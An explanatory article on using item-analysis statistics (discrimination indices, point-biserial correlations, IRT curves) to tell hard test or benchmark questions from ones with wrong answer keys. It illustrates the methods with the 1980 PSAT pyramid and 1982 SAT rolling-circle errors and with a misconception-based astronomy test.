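# Using answer patterns to find questions that most respondents get systematically wrong

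## How item analysis tells a hard question from a faulty one

Item analysis is the statistical study of how people or AI models answer the individual questions of a test. Examiners have used it since the early twentieth century to check their questions after a test, and AI researchers now apply the same measures to benchmarks, the question sets they use to compare models. The analyst starts with a table of results that has one row for each test taker and one column for each question. Without reading the questions, the analyst can often use this table to distinguish those whose recorded answer is probably wrong from those that are merely difficult.

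An item is one question of a test or benchmark, and a respondent is the person or model that answers it. (When a panel grades AI outputs, each output is an item and each grader is a respondent.) In a multiple-choice item, the key is the option the writer recorded as correct, and the other options are distractors. The key can be wrong because the writer can be mistaken. The majority answer is the option that the most respondents choose, even if fewer than half choose it. A respondent's ability is an estimate of overall competence, usually based on their answers to the other items. A flag is a statistical signal that someone should review an item, though many flagged items turn out to be fine.

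### Why most respondents miss an item

Sometimes the item is hard and that is all. Most respondents lack the knowledge, and their wrong answers tend to scatter over the distractors.

Sometimes respondents share a misconception, a false belief that leads many of them to the same wrong answer. AI models have misconceptions too. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* describes a 100-question test given ten times in all. One question asked for the smallest human chromosome, which is chromosome 21. Half of the answers were wrong, and every wrong answer was chromosome 22. Chromosomes are numbered roughly from largest to smallest, so 22 is the natural guess for anyone who knows the numbering but hasn't looked up the lengths.

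In other cases the item is faulty. The key may be wrong, so that respondents marked wrong are actually right. The wording may allow two defensible answers or invite a misreading. In *Negatively-Worded Multiple Choice Questions*, Chiavaroli describes otherwise strong students who get "which of these is not" questions wrong because they answer as if the "not" were absent. Highlighting the negative word does not prevent this mistake. The scoring may also be at fault, as when a grading program that compares text literally rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2".

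*Detection of flawed multiple-choice questions in preclinical medical education* (Srisomsak, Sitticharoon and colleagues, 2025) covers six years of examinations at a Bangkok medical school. The school corrected 81 of 14,238 items, or 0.6%. Of those 81, 46.9% had more than one right answer and 40.7% had a wrong key. The school gave everyone the point for another 7.4% and removed the remaining 4.9%. Faults of this kind were rare per item, but a quarter of the 236 examinations contained at least one.

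### Difficulty and discrimination

The simplest statistic is difficulty, written p, which is the share of answers that match the key. Despite the name, a lower p means a harder item. p alone cannot distinguish a hard item from a faulty one, because if 30% of answers match the key, p is 0.30 whether the other 70% of respondents lack knowledge, share a misconception, or have the right answer to an item with a wrong key.

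Looking at who misses an item helps show whether it is hard or faulty. If the key (the answer scored as correct) is right, respondents who do well on the rest of the test should choose it more often than those who do badly. Discrimination measures that difference, and it is negative when the weaker respondents choose the key more often.

The oldest way to compute it needs only counting. Rank the respondents by total score, take the top 27% and the bottom 27%, and subtract the share of the bottom group that chose the key from the share of the top group that did:

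$$DI = p_U - p_L$$

The result runs from −1 to +1. *Dimension-corrected discrimination index* (Metsämuuronen, 2025) traces this upper-minus-lower index to Long and Sandiford in 1935 and Kelley in 1939. The 27% cut-off is a compromise, because smaller groups differ more in ability but contain fewer people. It works best when scores follow a bell curve and respondents get about half of the test right. Kelley pointed out that the best cut-off changes with the score distribution, and people have argued for 33%, 25% and 20%, which Metsämuuronen prefers. The choice matters little for finding wrong answer keys, which depends on the sign of the index and its rough size.

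The index ignores everyone in the middle. The point-biserial correlation uses all respondents. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the test score and a variable that is 1 for respondents who chose the key and 0 for the rest, and it simplifies to

$$r_{pb} = \frac{M_p - M_q}{SD}\sqrt{pq}$$

where $M_p$ is the mean test score of those who chose the key, $M_q$ the mean score of those who did not, $SD$ the standard deviation of all the scores, and $q = 1 - p$. Most textbooks ask for at least 0.20; Kehoe (1995), in *Basic Item Analysis for Multiple-Choice Tests*, settles for 0.15.

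The factor $\sqrt{pq}$ equals 0.50 when half the respondents choose the key, 0.46 at p = 0.30 and only 0.22 at p = 0.05, so the same gap in mean scores gives a much smaller correlation on a very hard item. This effect appears in real tests. *Examination of the Quality of Multiple-choice Items on Classroom Tests* (DiBattista and Kurzawa, 2011) analysed 1,198 items from 16 tests at a Canadian university. More than 80% of items with p between 0.50 and 0.80 had a correlation of at least 0.20, compared with 42% of items with p from 0.20 to 0.29 and none with p below 0.10. A weak positive correlation is therefore roughly what to expect on a hard item, and is poor evidence of a fault.

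Negative values occurred on 4% of the Canadian items, and DiBattista and Kurzawa name unclear wording and a second correct option as possible causes. Such items hurt the best students most. On one test, where 8% of the items had negative values, dropping them would have raised the scores of the top quarter by 4.4 percentage points on average and those of the bottom quarter by 1.3. The 4% figure is several times the 0.6% of items that the Bangkok school corrected. The schools and examinations differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many items with negative discrimination have nothing wrong with their keys.

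### Leaving the item out of the score

The total score includes the item being analyzed, so anyone who gets that item right has one more point for that reason alone. This inflates the correlation between the item and the total. *Part-whole inflation*, a help page for the item-analysis program Lertap, describes the effect as minimal on long tests and possibly noticeable on tests of about 30 items or fewer.

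An item correlates with the total score partly because its own point is included in the total. *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam* (Testa, Toscano and Rosato, 2018) reports an exam in which each student answered 30 items and the scores had a standard deviation of 5.1. Suppose the result on one of those items were a coin flip. Its variance would be 0.25, its standard deviation 0.5, and its only connection with the total would be the point it contributes. Its correlation with the total would then be 0.25 / (0.5 × 5.1), or about 0.10, which is half the usual threshold of 0.20 even though the item measures nothing.

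The remedy is to correlate the item with the rest score, the respondent's score on all the other items. Metsämuuronen credits this correction to Henrysson (1963), in *Correction of item-total correlations in item analysis*. When the key is wrong, the correction matters more than one would expect from the small numbers, because respondents who chose the wrong option get an undeserved point. That point raises their total scores, which pushes a negative item-total correlation towards zero and may hide it.

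### The curve behind the numbers

Both measures compress into one number something that has a shape: how the chance of choosing the key changes as ability rises. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models for that shape. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, describe them as latent factor models, which means that nobody observes ability directly and the model infers it from all the answers together. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a respondent of ability θ answers correctly is

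$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the respondent's ability, measured in standard deviations from the average. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a respondent has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and its discrimination, a, sets how steeply the curve climbs at that point. If a = 1.5 and b = 1, the chance is 18% for an average respondent, 50% at θ = 1, and 82% at θ = 2. If a is negative, the curve falls as ability rises, so the most able respondents do worst.

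Plotting success against a scale of competence goes back at least to 1925, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone plotted children's success on an intelligence test against their ages. The modern theory took form later. *Item Response Theory* (Carlson and von Davier, 2013) begins its history of the work at the Educational Testing Service, the American testing organisation, with Fred Lord and Bert Green in the 1950s.

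In practice, the curve and the simple correlations give much the same information. Forthmann, Förster and colleagues (2020), in *How Much g Is in the Distractor?*, use the item-score correlation in place of the parameter *a* when a pilot sample is too small to fit the model. The choice between the two approaches depends on the data and the assumptions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing every model's answer to every benchmark question, and provides an archive of 10.7 million responses from 444 models. It notes that the classical measures need few assumptions, while the usual IRT models hold only if a single ability drives the answers, which analysts ought to check. Small samples are a problem for both approaches. The number of models per dataset in that archive ranges from 252 down to 11, and in the smallest dataset a group of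 27% of the models would contain only three.

### The same measures for each distractor

An analyst can compute the upper-minus-lower index or the point-biserial correlation for any option, not just the keyed answer, by counting who chose it. A good distractor has a negative value, since it should attract weak respondents more than able ones.

Within each score group, the shares of all the options and blank answers add up to 100%, so the indices of all these responses add up to zero. When the key's index is negative, some other response must have a positive one, and the next step is to find out which. If several distractors have small positive indices, able respondents may be guessing or may disagree about what the question means. If the positive value is concentrated on one option, its answer pattern resembles a key's. *A Practical Comparison of Selected Methods of Evaluating Multiple-Choice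 Options* (Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek, 2020) reproduces a guideline that suspects a key error when the item is difficult, the key barely discriminates, and one distractor has the profile expected of a good key. Kehoe similarly advises double-checking an item that most students miss, but not changing it for that reason alone. A distractor is suspect if more students choose it than any other option, including the key, especially if its correlation with the total score is positive.

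A positive correlation for a distractor is weaker evidence on a hard item, as Attali and Fraenkel (2000), in *The point-biserial as a discrimination index for distractors in multiple-choice items*, showed. The usual formula compares respondents who chose the distractor with everybody who did not, and on a hard item "everybody who did not" consists largely of people who chose other wrong options. If those people are weaker still, the distractor gets a positive correlation even though its choosers score well below the people who chose the key. Attali and Fraenkel's alternative compares only those two groups:

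$$PB_{DC} = \frac{M_D - M_{DC}}{S_{DC}}\sqrt{\frac{P_D}{P_C}}$$

$M_D$ is the mean score of those who chose the distractor, $M_{DC}$ and $S_{DC}$ are the mean and standard deviation for everyone who chose either the distractor or the key, and $P_D$ and $P_C$ are the shares choosing each. When Testa and colleagues applied both formulas to 635 distractors, 88.3% had the expected negative value under the usual formula and 95.3% under the alternative. So more than half of the distractors that looked faulty under the usual formula did so only because it makes the wrong comparison. But the alternative assumes that the key is correct, which an analyst looking for wrong keys cannot do, so it makes sense to compute both.

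### Two items that 70 of 100 respondents miss

Suppose 100 respondents take a test, and the answer key lists B as correct for two of its items. Thirty respondents choose B on each item, so p = 0.30 for both. The table splits the respondents by their score on the other items.

| Item and option | Top 27 | Middle 46 | Bottom 27 | All 100 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1, B (key) | 6 | 15 | 9 | 30 | −0.11 |
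| Item 1, C | 19 | 20 | 8 | 47 | +0.41 |
| Item 1, A or D | 2 | 11 | 10 | 23 | −0.30 |
| Item 2, B (key) | 18 | 7 | 5 | 30 | +0.48 |
| Item 2, C | 7 | 30 | 15 | 52 | −0.30 |
| Item 2, A or D | 2 | 9 | 7 | 18 | −0.19 |

On item 1, the discrimination index is (6 − 9)/27, or −0.11, for the keyed answer, B, and (19 − 8)/27, or +0.41, for option C. Most able respondents choose C, while weak ones are spread across all the options. The table would show this pattern if someone had entered B as the key by mistake instead of C.

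Most of the evidence against item 1 comes from option C. The key's value of −0.11 rests on a difference of three people. Metsämuuronen notes that the index has no established sampling distribution, so there is no proper significance test, but treating the two groups as separate samples gives a rough standard error of 0.12 for each value. The key's −0.11 could therefore easily be chance, while C's +0.41 is more than three standard errors from zero. A rule that looked only for negative keys would flag item 1 on weak evidence, and would pass it if a few people had answered differently.

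Even so, the table does not prove that the key is wrong. Chiavaroli's negatively worded questions can produce the same pattern with a correct key, if the strong students know the material but overlook the "not". Somebody has to read the question to tell whether the key or the wording is at fault.

Item 2 has the same p, and even more people choose C. But 18 of the top 27 choose the key against 5 of the bottom 27, which gives an index of +0.48. The index for C is (7 − 15)/27, or −0.30. A shared misconception produces this pattern when the ablest respondents don't hold it, and the item is sound although 70% miss it. The middle group does no better than the bottom one (7 of 46 against 5 of 27), so the item separates the best from everyone else but does little to rank the rest, which is all an examiner needs for some purposes.

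The point-biserial correlation leads to the same conclusion. Suppose there are 40 other items, the three groups average 32, 24 and 16 on them, and the overall standard deviation is 6.5. Suppose also that within each group, the respondents who chose each option have the same average score as the whole group. On item 1, respondents who chose B then average 23.2 on the other items and the rest average 24.3, which gives B a correlation of −0.08, while C has +0.27. On item 2, the key has a correlation of +0.35 and C has −0.20.

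The Bangkok school's staff sent an item to the course director if p was below 0.25 or the point-biserial correlation was negative. They also looked by hand for items where the key was not the most popular option, or where several options were about equally popular. Srisomsak and colleagues had both statistics for 77 of the 81 corrected items. Of these, 66 (85.7%) met at least one of the two thresholds. About 80% had a low p, and about half had a negative correlation.

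Items with a wrong key behaved much like item 1. Of the 33 such items, 24 had both a low p and a negative correlation, and the true answer had higher values than the recorded one on both measures. Items with two right answers were harder to catch because able respondents split between the two, which gives both options similar, unremarkable correlations. Ten of the eleven items that the thresholds missed had two right answers. The miss rate of 14.3% is probably an underestimate, because it counts only faults that somebody eventually found, and faults that left no trace in the statistics were less likely to be found.

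### When there is no key

Now suppose that nobody has recorded the correct answer to item 2. The analyst has only the 100 responses, and the obvious choice is C, the majority answer, with 52. The analyst can check this choice against the answer pattern by treating C as a provisional key and computing its discrimination like that of any other key.

The index for C is (7 − 15)/27 = −0.30. The respondents who do best on the other items tend to reject this majority answer, and those who do worst are about twice as likely to choose it. One would expect this pattern if C were a common mistake, but not if it were right. The analyst therefore flags the item as one where the majority is probably wrong and examines B first, since B has an index of +0.48. On item 1, the same procedure gives C an index of +0.41 and raises no flag, which is the right result if C is the true answer. Neither calculation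 uses the recorded key.

The method does use the scores on the other items, and it assumes that those items measure ability well. This assumption can fail if the other items test something else. Kehoe limits all of the advice above to tests on a unified body of material, where a student is unlikely to do well on one part and badly on another. A high score in algebra is little evidence that a student is right about medieval history. Worse, many of the other items may depend on the same false belief, with keys that contain the same error or were also taken from the majority answer. Respondents who hold the belief then get the highest scores, and the wrong majority answer shows clearly positive discrimination. In the example, the other items have trustworthy keys, so this second problem does not arise. Estimating ability when no item has a key is harder.

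The method can also fail when ability is measured well, if too few respondents know the answer. This is Attali and Fraenkel's point again. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents choose the wrong option C and average 25 on the other items, 35 scatter over other wrong options and average 21, and 5 choose the right answer and average 34. The 40 who rejected C average only 22.6. With a standard deviation of 6.5 as before, C has a correlation of +0.18, and nothing suggests that the majority is wrong. The right answer has a correlation of +0.35, so an analyst who computed the statistic for every option, not just the majority answer, would have some evidence that the majority is wrong. But that evidence would rest on five people, and on a long test some unpopular option will attract five strong respondents by luck.

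### When everyone misses the item

The limiting case is an item that no respondent answers correctly. Every respondent then scores zero on the item, and a score that does not vary cannot correlate with anything. In the point-biserial formula, $M_p$ is the mean score of an empty group, so it is undefined. The upper-minus-lower index is 0 − 0 = 0, both for an excellent question far above the level of the class and for a question whose key is nonsense. One of the 16 Canadian tests contained an item that all 109 students missed. In IRT terms, b lies so far above the respondents' abilities that their answers cover only the flat left-hand end of the curve, and the slope cannot be estimated from them.

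A question that nearly everyone gets wrong hardly separates strong respondents from weak ones, but people and models alike tend to assume that the hardest items separate them best. DiBattista and Kurzawa met instructors who believed this. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which introduces a dataset for testing language models on educational tasks, had models judge which items discriminate better, and every model did worse than chance. The suggested explanation is that the models take harder problems to be more discriminating. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) reports that models also could not reliably predict the discrimination of English reading questions from their text. Having a varied set of models answer the questions, and correlating each item with the rest score, worked better, but the resulting values had a rank correlation of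 only 0.231 with those from human test takers. For now, measuring an item's discrimination reliably requires answers from the respondents one wants to know about.

When everyone misses an item, their choice of distractors may still be informative. If the able respondents choose C and the weak ones choose D, then C has a positive index and the key is worth rechecking, whatever its own statistics. This comparison is impossible when all respondents give the *same* wrong answer. Every option is then constant, so there is no minority whose ability can be compared with the majority's, and the column of answers is identical to that of an easy item that everyone gets right. In the medical genetics test, 88 of the 100 items had the same score in all ten administrations, and only the key could show that those answers were all correct.

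## Two faulty College Board questions from 1980 and 1982

In October 1980 about 830,000 American high school students took the PSAT, the practice version of the SAT college admission test. The answer key was wrong for one of its mathematics questions. According to the College Board, which sponsored both tests, a question on the May 1982 SAT had no correct option. Researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which wrote and scored the tests, later studied the answers to both questions. This makes the questions good test cases for item analysis when the most able respondents make the same mistake as the test writers.

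### Five faces or seven

Question 44 of the PSAT showed a triangular pyramid, ABCD, and a square pyramid, EFGHI. All the faces except the square base were equilateral triangles of the same size. Students had to imagine placing face ABC on face EFG so that the corners met, then say how many exposed faces the new solid would have. The options were five, six, seven, eight and nine.

The keyed answer was seven. According to Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT*, the reasoning was that the two pyramids have nine faces in total and joining them hides two. This assumes that the other seven all remain separate faces.

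Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, gave five as his answer. Time's *Crumbling the Pyramids* reports that ETS marked 48 of his 50 answers right, and that he was convinced his answer to question 44 was also right and built a model to prove it.

Lowen was right because of the angles at which the faces meet. In a regular tetrahedron (the triangular pyramid), neighbouring faces meet at an angle whose cosine is 1/3. The square pyramid is half of a regular octahedron, where the cosine is −1/3. Two of the three edges of the glued triangle are slanted edges of the square pyramid, and at each of these the two angles add up to a straight line:

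$$\arccos\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right) + \arccos\left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 70.5^\circ + 109.5^\circ = 180^\circ$$

So faces ABD and EGH lie in one plane and form a rhombus, and ACD and EFI form another. At the third edge, where the square pyramid's triangle meets its base, the angles are 70.5° and 54.7°, which don't add up to 180°, so the faces don't merge. The combined solid is a slanted triangular prism with five faces: two rhombuses, two triangles and the square.

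The University of Washington's *Dihedral Angles of Regular Octahedron and Regular Tetrahedron are Supplementary* gives an argument without trigonometry. A tetrahedron with edges of length 2 can be cut into four small tetrahedra at the corners and an octahedron in the middle. Each face of the large tetrahedron is flat and runs across both kinds of piece, so the dihedral angles of the two solids must add up to 180°. Futility Closet (2009) gives a quicker check. When two of the square pyramids stand side by side, the tetrahedron fits the gap between them, and filling it makes a tent shape with flat sides.

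ETS accepted Lowen's answer. Math Lair reports that 240,000 scores were raised, by an average of one point. The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer* gives almost 250,000 raised scores and a cost to ETS of $110,000. The same question had already appeared on an SAT in 1979. ETS raised the scores of students who had taken that test as juniors but not as seniors, presumably because colleges had already decided on the seniors' applications.

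### A third answer

The following month a Harvard graduate student, Lawrence Denenberg, argued that the answer was eight. The wording doesn't require the two pyramids to lie on opposite sides of the shared face, so Denenberg put the tetrahedron inside the square pyramid, with its tip poking out through the square base. The resulting solid has the four triangular faces of the square pyramid, what remains of the base, and three small faces on the tip.

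James Braswell of ETS agreed that eight was also correct, but ETS refused to change the scores again. Braswell argued that the test was for general students and not for "math professors or graduate students". Another ETS official conceded to The Harvard Crimson that students were supposed to treat the pyramids as solid, but that the question did not include this instruction.

It is understandable that ETS stopped there. A student who chose eight in October had probably subtracted one hidden face instead of two. But a student could also reach five by mistake, for example by counting only the faces of the square pyramid, and ETS gave credit for five regardless of the student's reasoning, which the answer sheet did not record.

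### Searching 830,000 answers for the error

Wainer (1981), in *Pyramid Power*, reexamined the responses of almost 830,000 students to see whether item analysis could have exposed the wrong key. Wainer concluded that even detailed statistical analysis of a sample this large would have given no clue to the mistake.

The following invented numbers for 100 students show how this can happen. As in the earlier examples, the groups are the top and bottom 27% by score on the other questions.

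| Option | Top 27 | Middle 46 | Bottom 27 | All 100 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven (key) | 20 | 24 | 7 | 51 | +0.48 |
| Five (correct) | 5 | 14 | 10 | 29 | −0.19 |
| Six, eight or nine | 2 | 8 | 10 | 20 | −0.30 |

This looks like an excellent item because about half the students choose the key, able students choose it far more often, and the distractors attract weak students. If ETS had recorded the correct answer, five, as the key, the item would have had a p of 0.29 and an index of −0.19, and one popular distractor would have had an index of +0.48. An analyst would then have suspected a key error and proposed changing the key to seven, which is wrong.

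The reason is that a student needs two separate abilities to get the pyramid question right. The first is to picture the solids and count the faces correctly, which is the sort of thing the rest of the test measures. The second is to notice that some faces merge. Write $c(\theta)$ for the share of students of ability θ who can do the counting, and $n(\theta)$ for the share of those who also notice the merging. Leaving guesses aside, the share who choose seven is

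$$P_{\text{seven}}(\theta) = c(\theta)\,\bigl(1 - n(\theta)\bigr)$$

If 30% of weak students and 90% of strong ones can count the faces, and nobody notices that some faces merge, those same percentages will choose the keyed answer, seven. If one in twenty of the strong students who can count also notices the merging, the share of strong students choosing seven falls only to 85.5%. Two thirds of the strong students who can count would have to notice before seven stopped discriminating between the two groups. Answer patterns therefore expose a wrong key only when a large share of the strongest students know the right answer.

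More data don't help. With 830,000 students, the top and bottom groups contain about 224,000 each, and the standard error of the discrimination index is at most 0.0015. The analyst then knows almost exactly how strongly the wrong key discriminates. (A panel of AI models that share an error has the same weakness, however many models it contains.)

If the students who chose five were the ones whose scores were raised, they made up about 29% of the 830,000. It is hard to believe that so many had seen the faces merge. Many probably guessed or miscounted. Their right answers would lower the average ability of the students who chose five and hide the few who had Lowen's reason. Khovanova (2011), in *Tetrahedron Problems*, passes on a reader's account of a competition that used the same problem, where the right answer was rumoured to correlate negatively with the score on the whole test. This is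 only a rumour, but it is plausible because right answers reached by mistake could explain it.

Methods for finding wrong keys usually assume a clerical slip, in which the ablest respondents know the answer but the file contains another letter. *Early Detection of Item Miskey on a CAT* describes a simulation of a computer-adaptive test in which eight of more than 1,400 items had deliberately wrong keys. One statistic it studied was the upper asymptote, the level that the key's curve approaches among the ablest respondents. It should be near 1 for a sound item and much lower for one with a wrong key. That expectation is reasonable for clerical slips, but on the pyramid question most of the ablest respondents may well have chosen seven, the keyed answer, and then the curve would have kept climbing.

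### The rolling circle

A question on the SAT of 1 May 1982 showed a small circle, A, touching a larger circle, B, with three times the radius. Test takers had to find how many revolutions A makes as it rolls around B until its centre first returns to its starting point. The options were 3/2, 3, 6, 9/2 and 9, and the answer key listed 3 as correct.

The intended solution was to divide B's circumference by A's. B's is three times as long, so A should turn three times. This would be right if A rolled along a straight line of that length. Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982) printed the College Board's correction that going around the circle adds one more revolution, so the answer should have been 4.

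The proof follows the centre of A. Call the radii r and R. The centre of A is always at a distance R + r from the centre of B, so in one trip it travels 2π(R + r). Because A rolls without slipping, the point where it touches B is momentarily at rest, and A's centre moves forward 2πr for each full turn that A makes. The number of turns is

$$\frac{2\pi(R+r)}{2\pi r} = \frac{R+r}{r} = \frac{R}{r} + 1$$

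With R = 3r, the formula gives 4. It is easy to check with two equal coins, where it gives two turns but most people expect one. Scientific American's *The SAT Problem That Everybody Got Wrong* suggests imagining a coin rolling around a poppy seed. The path along the seed's edge has almost no length, but the coin still turns once.

Someone looking down at the page would see A turn four times, but an observer rotating with the line joining the two centres would see it turn only three times. Veritasium's 2023 video *The SAT Question Everyone Got Wrong* demonstrates both counts and adds that in astronomy a revolution is an orbit, which would make the answer 1.

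Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers (1983), in *Was There One Distractor Too Many?*, examined the answers of more than 100,000 students and ran two small studies with a physical model of the circles. They found that one could call the question ambiguous because it doesn't specify the frame of reference, but that almost no one noticed the omission. Their verdict is milder than the College Board's, since 3 is correct in one of the frames. But it does little to vindicate the students who chose 3, because most of them presumably didn't notice the missing frame and just divided the circumferences.

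This error was even harder to detect through item analysis than the one in the pyramid question. The PSAT options included the correct answer, so an analyst could compute its discrimination, although the result would have been misleading. On the SAT, 4 was not an option, so a student who had worked it out had to leave the question blank or mark something else. Doug Jungreis, one of three students who reported the error, marked 3 because, as he later explained, "I figured that's what they wanted," and his answer cannot be distinguished in the data from that of a student who believed 3 was correct.

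The College Board dropped the question and rescored about 300,000 tests. According to an Associated Press report in The Michigan Daily (1982), this moved scores up or down by 10 points on a scale from 200 to 800. Some students therefore lost points because of the College Board's mistake, whereas the PSAT correction had raised scores.

### How the errors came to light

Both errors came to light because students wrote in to explain them. Most accounts credit Lowen alone with the pyramid question, though Futility Closet mentions several students. Three students at high schools in New York, Jungreis, Shivan Kartha and Bruce Taub, separately found the 1982 error. According to Veritasium, a director at ETS recalled that they wrote that ETS was wrong and proved it, rather than suggesting a possible alternative answer.

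A third question from the period, on the October 1980 SAT, was also faulty. It asked which row of numbers contained both the square of an integer and the cube of a different integer. The key was the row 3, 8, 6, 9, 7, because 9 is 3² and 8 is 2³. Michael Galligan, a 17-year-old in New York State, pointed out that the row 5, 4, 3, 8, 2 also qualifies, since 4 is the square of −2 and 8 is the cube of 2. In New York State alone, ETS raised 20,000 of 87,000 scores by an average of 10 points, and between 40 and 50 more students won state scholarships.

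Any rule that waited for many complaints would have missed these errors, since 300,000 students sent only three letters. The letters were useful because anybody could check them. Few people will discover unprompted that the faces of the two pyramids merge, but anyone can confirm it in a few minutes with a cardboard model, and two coins are enough to cast doubt on the reasoning behind the answer 3. When an objection includes a reason, experts can verify the answer to a problem that most of them would get wrong on their own.

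Students can challenge a wrong answer key only if they can see it. In 1979, New York adopted a law that gave test takers the right to obtain the questions, their own answers and the correct ones. According to Education Week (1990), advocates argued that the law would let people challenge wrong answers, while the College Board and ETS lobbied against it. The law took effect in January 1980, and Math Lair calls it a direct cause of the discoveries by Lowen and Galligan. The pyramid question allows a rough comparison of testing before and after the law. Its wrong key went undetected on an SAT in 1979, and a student caught the error the next time ETS used the question. One question is weak evidence, but it fits what Wainer found in the PSAT responses. If the 1979 students answered similarly, item statistics would not have exposed the wrong key then either.

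Published questions are hard to reuse, so disclosure meant writing more tests. *California Adopts Disclosure Law for Standardized Test* (Heard, 1981) reports that ETS had to produce up to ten new tests a year instead of six or seven, and that test takers paid most of the added cost. The College Board still extended disclosure nationwide in March 1981, after about 269,000 scores were raised because of the two errors from October 1980.

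ETS had its own reviewers. *Tempting the Medicine Freaks* (Owen, 1985), a hostile but detailed account, describes how ETS tried out every new question in an unscored section of the SAT, and how two or three colleagues then answered and criticised the assembled test. An outside committee also received the test, with the answer key and about fifty pages of item statistics. Owen obtained the internal review papers for an SAT from May 1982. The reviewers often discussed whether ETS could defend a keyed answer if somebody complained. The test assembler left most of the criticised questions unchanged, partly because a reworded question needed a new trial. Owen's examples are all verbal, so they don't explain how the circle question got through. But a reviewer who sees 3 on the answer key and also gets 3 by dividing the circumferences has little reason to look further.

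A written justification gives the reviewer more to work with. A reviewer who reads "Nine faces, less the two that are hidden" may ask whether the other seven stay separate, which the bare answer "seven" would not prompt. The physicist Banesh Hoffmann had been pressing ETS for such explanations since the 1950s. His article *Testing* (Physics Today, October 1961) discusses a question about why potassium loses electrons under light more readily than lithium. The keyed answer was that potassium's outer electron is farther from the nucleus. Hoffmann argued that other options gave deeper causes of the same fact, and that item statistics could reveal neither the vague wording nor the choice of the most superficial answer as the key. He had no response data to show that thoughtful students suffered. Wainer's study later supported his general point about statistics with data on a different question.

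ETS's president replied on television that a committee had looked at the question again and found it satisfactory, but he gave no argument to examine. ETS's written defence was poor but more useful, because Hoffmann could point to the sentence where the argument failed. It implied that lithium does not show the photoelectric effect at all, while the question presupposes that lithium does, only less readily.

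New York law now requires a testing agency to keep a file of letters that challenge the key, scoring or wording of a disclosed question, add its written replies, and give copies to anyone who asks (New York State Senate, *Disclosure of test contents*). The agency still decides who gets credit, and Denenberg's answer of eight shows that this decision can remain open after everyone agrees on the mathematics. Response data can then help, because they show how many people chose each option and whose scores would change.

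Individuals have continued to find errors. Li (2003), in *PSAT scores raised to fix error*, reports that the College Board raised almost 500,000 scores by removing a writing question from the previous year's PSAT after a teacher, Kevin Keegan, challenged it.

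## Science tests built around common misconceptions

The College Board questions went wrong because their writers made a natural mistake without noticing it. Science education researchers put such mistakes into tests on purpose. They interview students, collect recurring false beliefs, and use them as wrong answer choices. The right answers are settled science, so the answer keys are not in doubt. The results show the answer pattern that a shared misconception produces when the strongest respondents no longer hold it.

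### An astronomy test made from students' own ideas

Sadler (1998), in *Psychometric Models of Student Conceptions in Science*, analysed a 47-item astronomy test for American students in grades 8 to 12, roughly ages 13 to 18. Each item offered the correct answer and four wrong ideas, which the test's developers took from interviews, open-ended written tests and earlier research. One item asked what causes night and day. In the research behind it, some children said that night comes when the sun goes behind hills, clouds or the moon, and others said that something spins or moves in a circle. Sadler left "God made it that way" out of the answer choices because only younger children seemed to believe it.

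| What causes night and day? | Share of students |
|---|---|
| The earth spins on its axis (key) | 66% |
| The earth moves around the sun | 26% |
| The sun goes around the earth | 4% |
| The earth moves in and out of the sun's shadow | 3% |
| Clouds block the sun's light | 0% |

Plausible distractors make a question much harder. In a 1969 national survey, 81% of nine-year-olds answered a similar question correctly, although they were years younger than Sadler's students. The wrong options were that the sun turns, that the moon turns and that the sun gets dark at night, and none mentioned the earth's orbit.

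The main sample was 1,250 students, who took the test at the start and end of an astronomy or earth science course. None of them got more than 40 of the 47 items right at the end. To see how people at the top of the scale answer the items, Sadler added 62 people from Harvard, ranging from undergraduates to 18 astronomy professors.

### Average students who do worse than weak ones

On a conventional test, the option curve of the key rises steadily with ability and the curves of the distractors fall. Sadler's curves look different. On the night-and-day item, the share of students choosing the key falls from 63% at two standard deviations below the mean to 46% at moderate ability, then rises to 100%. The orbit answer is popular among students of moderate ability and peaks at an ability of −0.4. A weak student can repeat that the earth spins without having any picture of it. Someone who has learned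 a little more also knows that the earth goes around the sun, and presumably uses that fact to explain night and day.

The left-hand side of this dip is not well established. The test measures ability precisely only from −0.9 upwards, which leaves out about the lowest tenth of the students. Below that, the curve depends heavily on Sadler's statistical model, which includes a "don't know" class for students with no preference among the options. The model puts 97% of the weakest students in this class, yet the curve for the right answer starts at 63%, when blind guessing among five options would give 20%. Either these students know something after all or the curve is too high at that end.

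All 47 items on the test had at least one distractor whose curve rose before it fell, and on 45 of them the correct answer's curve dipped. Sadler fitted the same model to the same students each time, so these 45 results are not independent confirmations. Cheating, which specialists had generally inferred from such curves, is an unlikely explanation here because the scores did not affect the students' grades.

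One item asked for the main reason that summer is hotter than winter. Only 12% of the students chose the correct answer, that the sun is higher in the sky, which concentrates its light on a smaller area. Another 45% chose the earth's changing distance from the sun, and 36% chose the changing distance between the sun and the northern hemisphere. The first wrong answer is most popular at an ability of −0.1 and the second at 1.2, while the correct answer doesn't reach 50% until 1.7. Over a long stretch of the scale, then, students of higher ability mostly move to a better wrong answer rather than to the correct one. The professors and astronomy graduate students all chose the correct answer. Teachers had expected 29% of students to get this item right at the start of a course and 76% at the end, so a teacher who saw only the 12% would have had good reason to suspect that the item was flawed.

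On another item, respondents had to say how far apart the sun and a nearby star would be if each were the size of a grape. The options were 1 foot, 1 yard, 100 yards, 1 mile and the correct answer, 100 miles. The larger the wrong answer, the higher the ability at which it is most popular (−0.2, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8 respectively), and the correct answer passes 50% at 0.9. Sadler had expected the item to test a memorised fact. Among the Harvard undergraduates and graduate students, 68% answered correctly and all the rest chose 1 mile.

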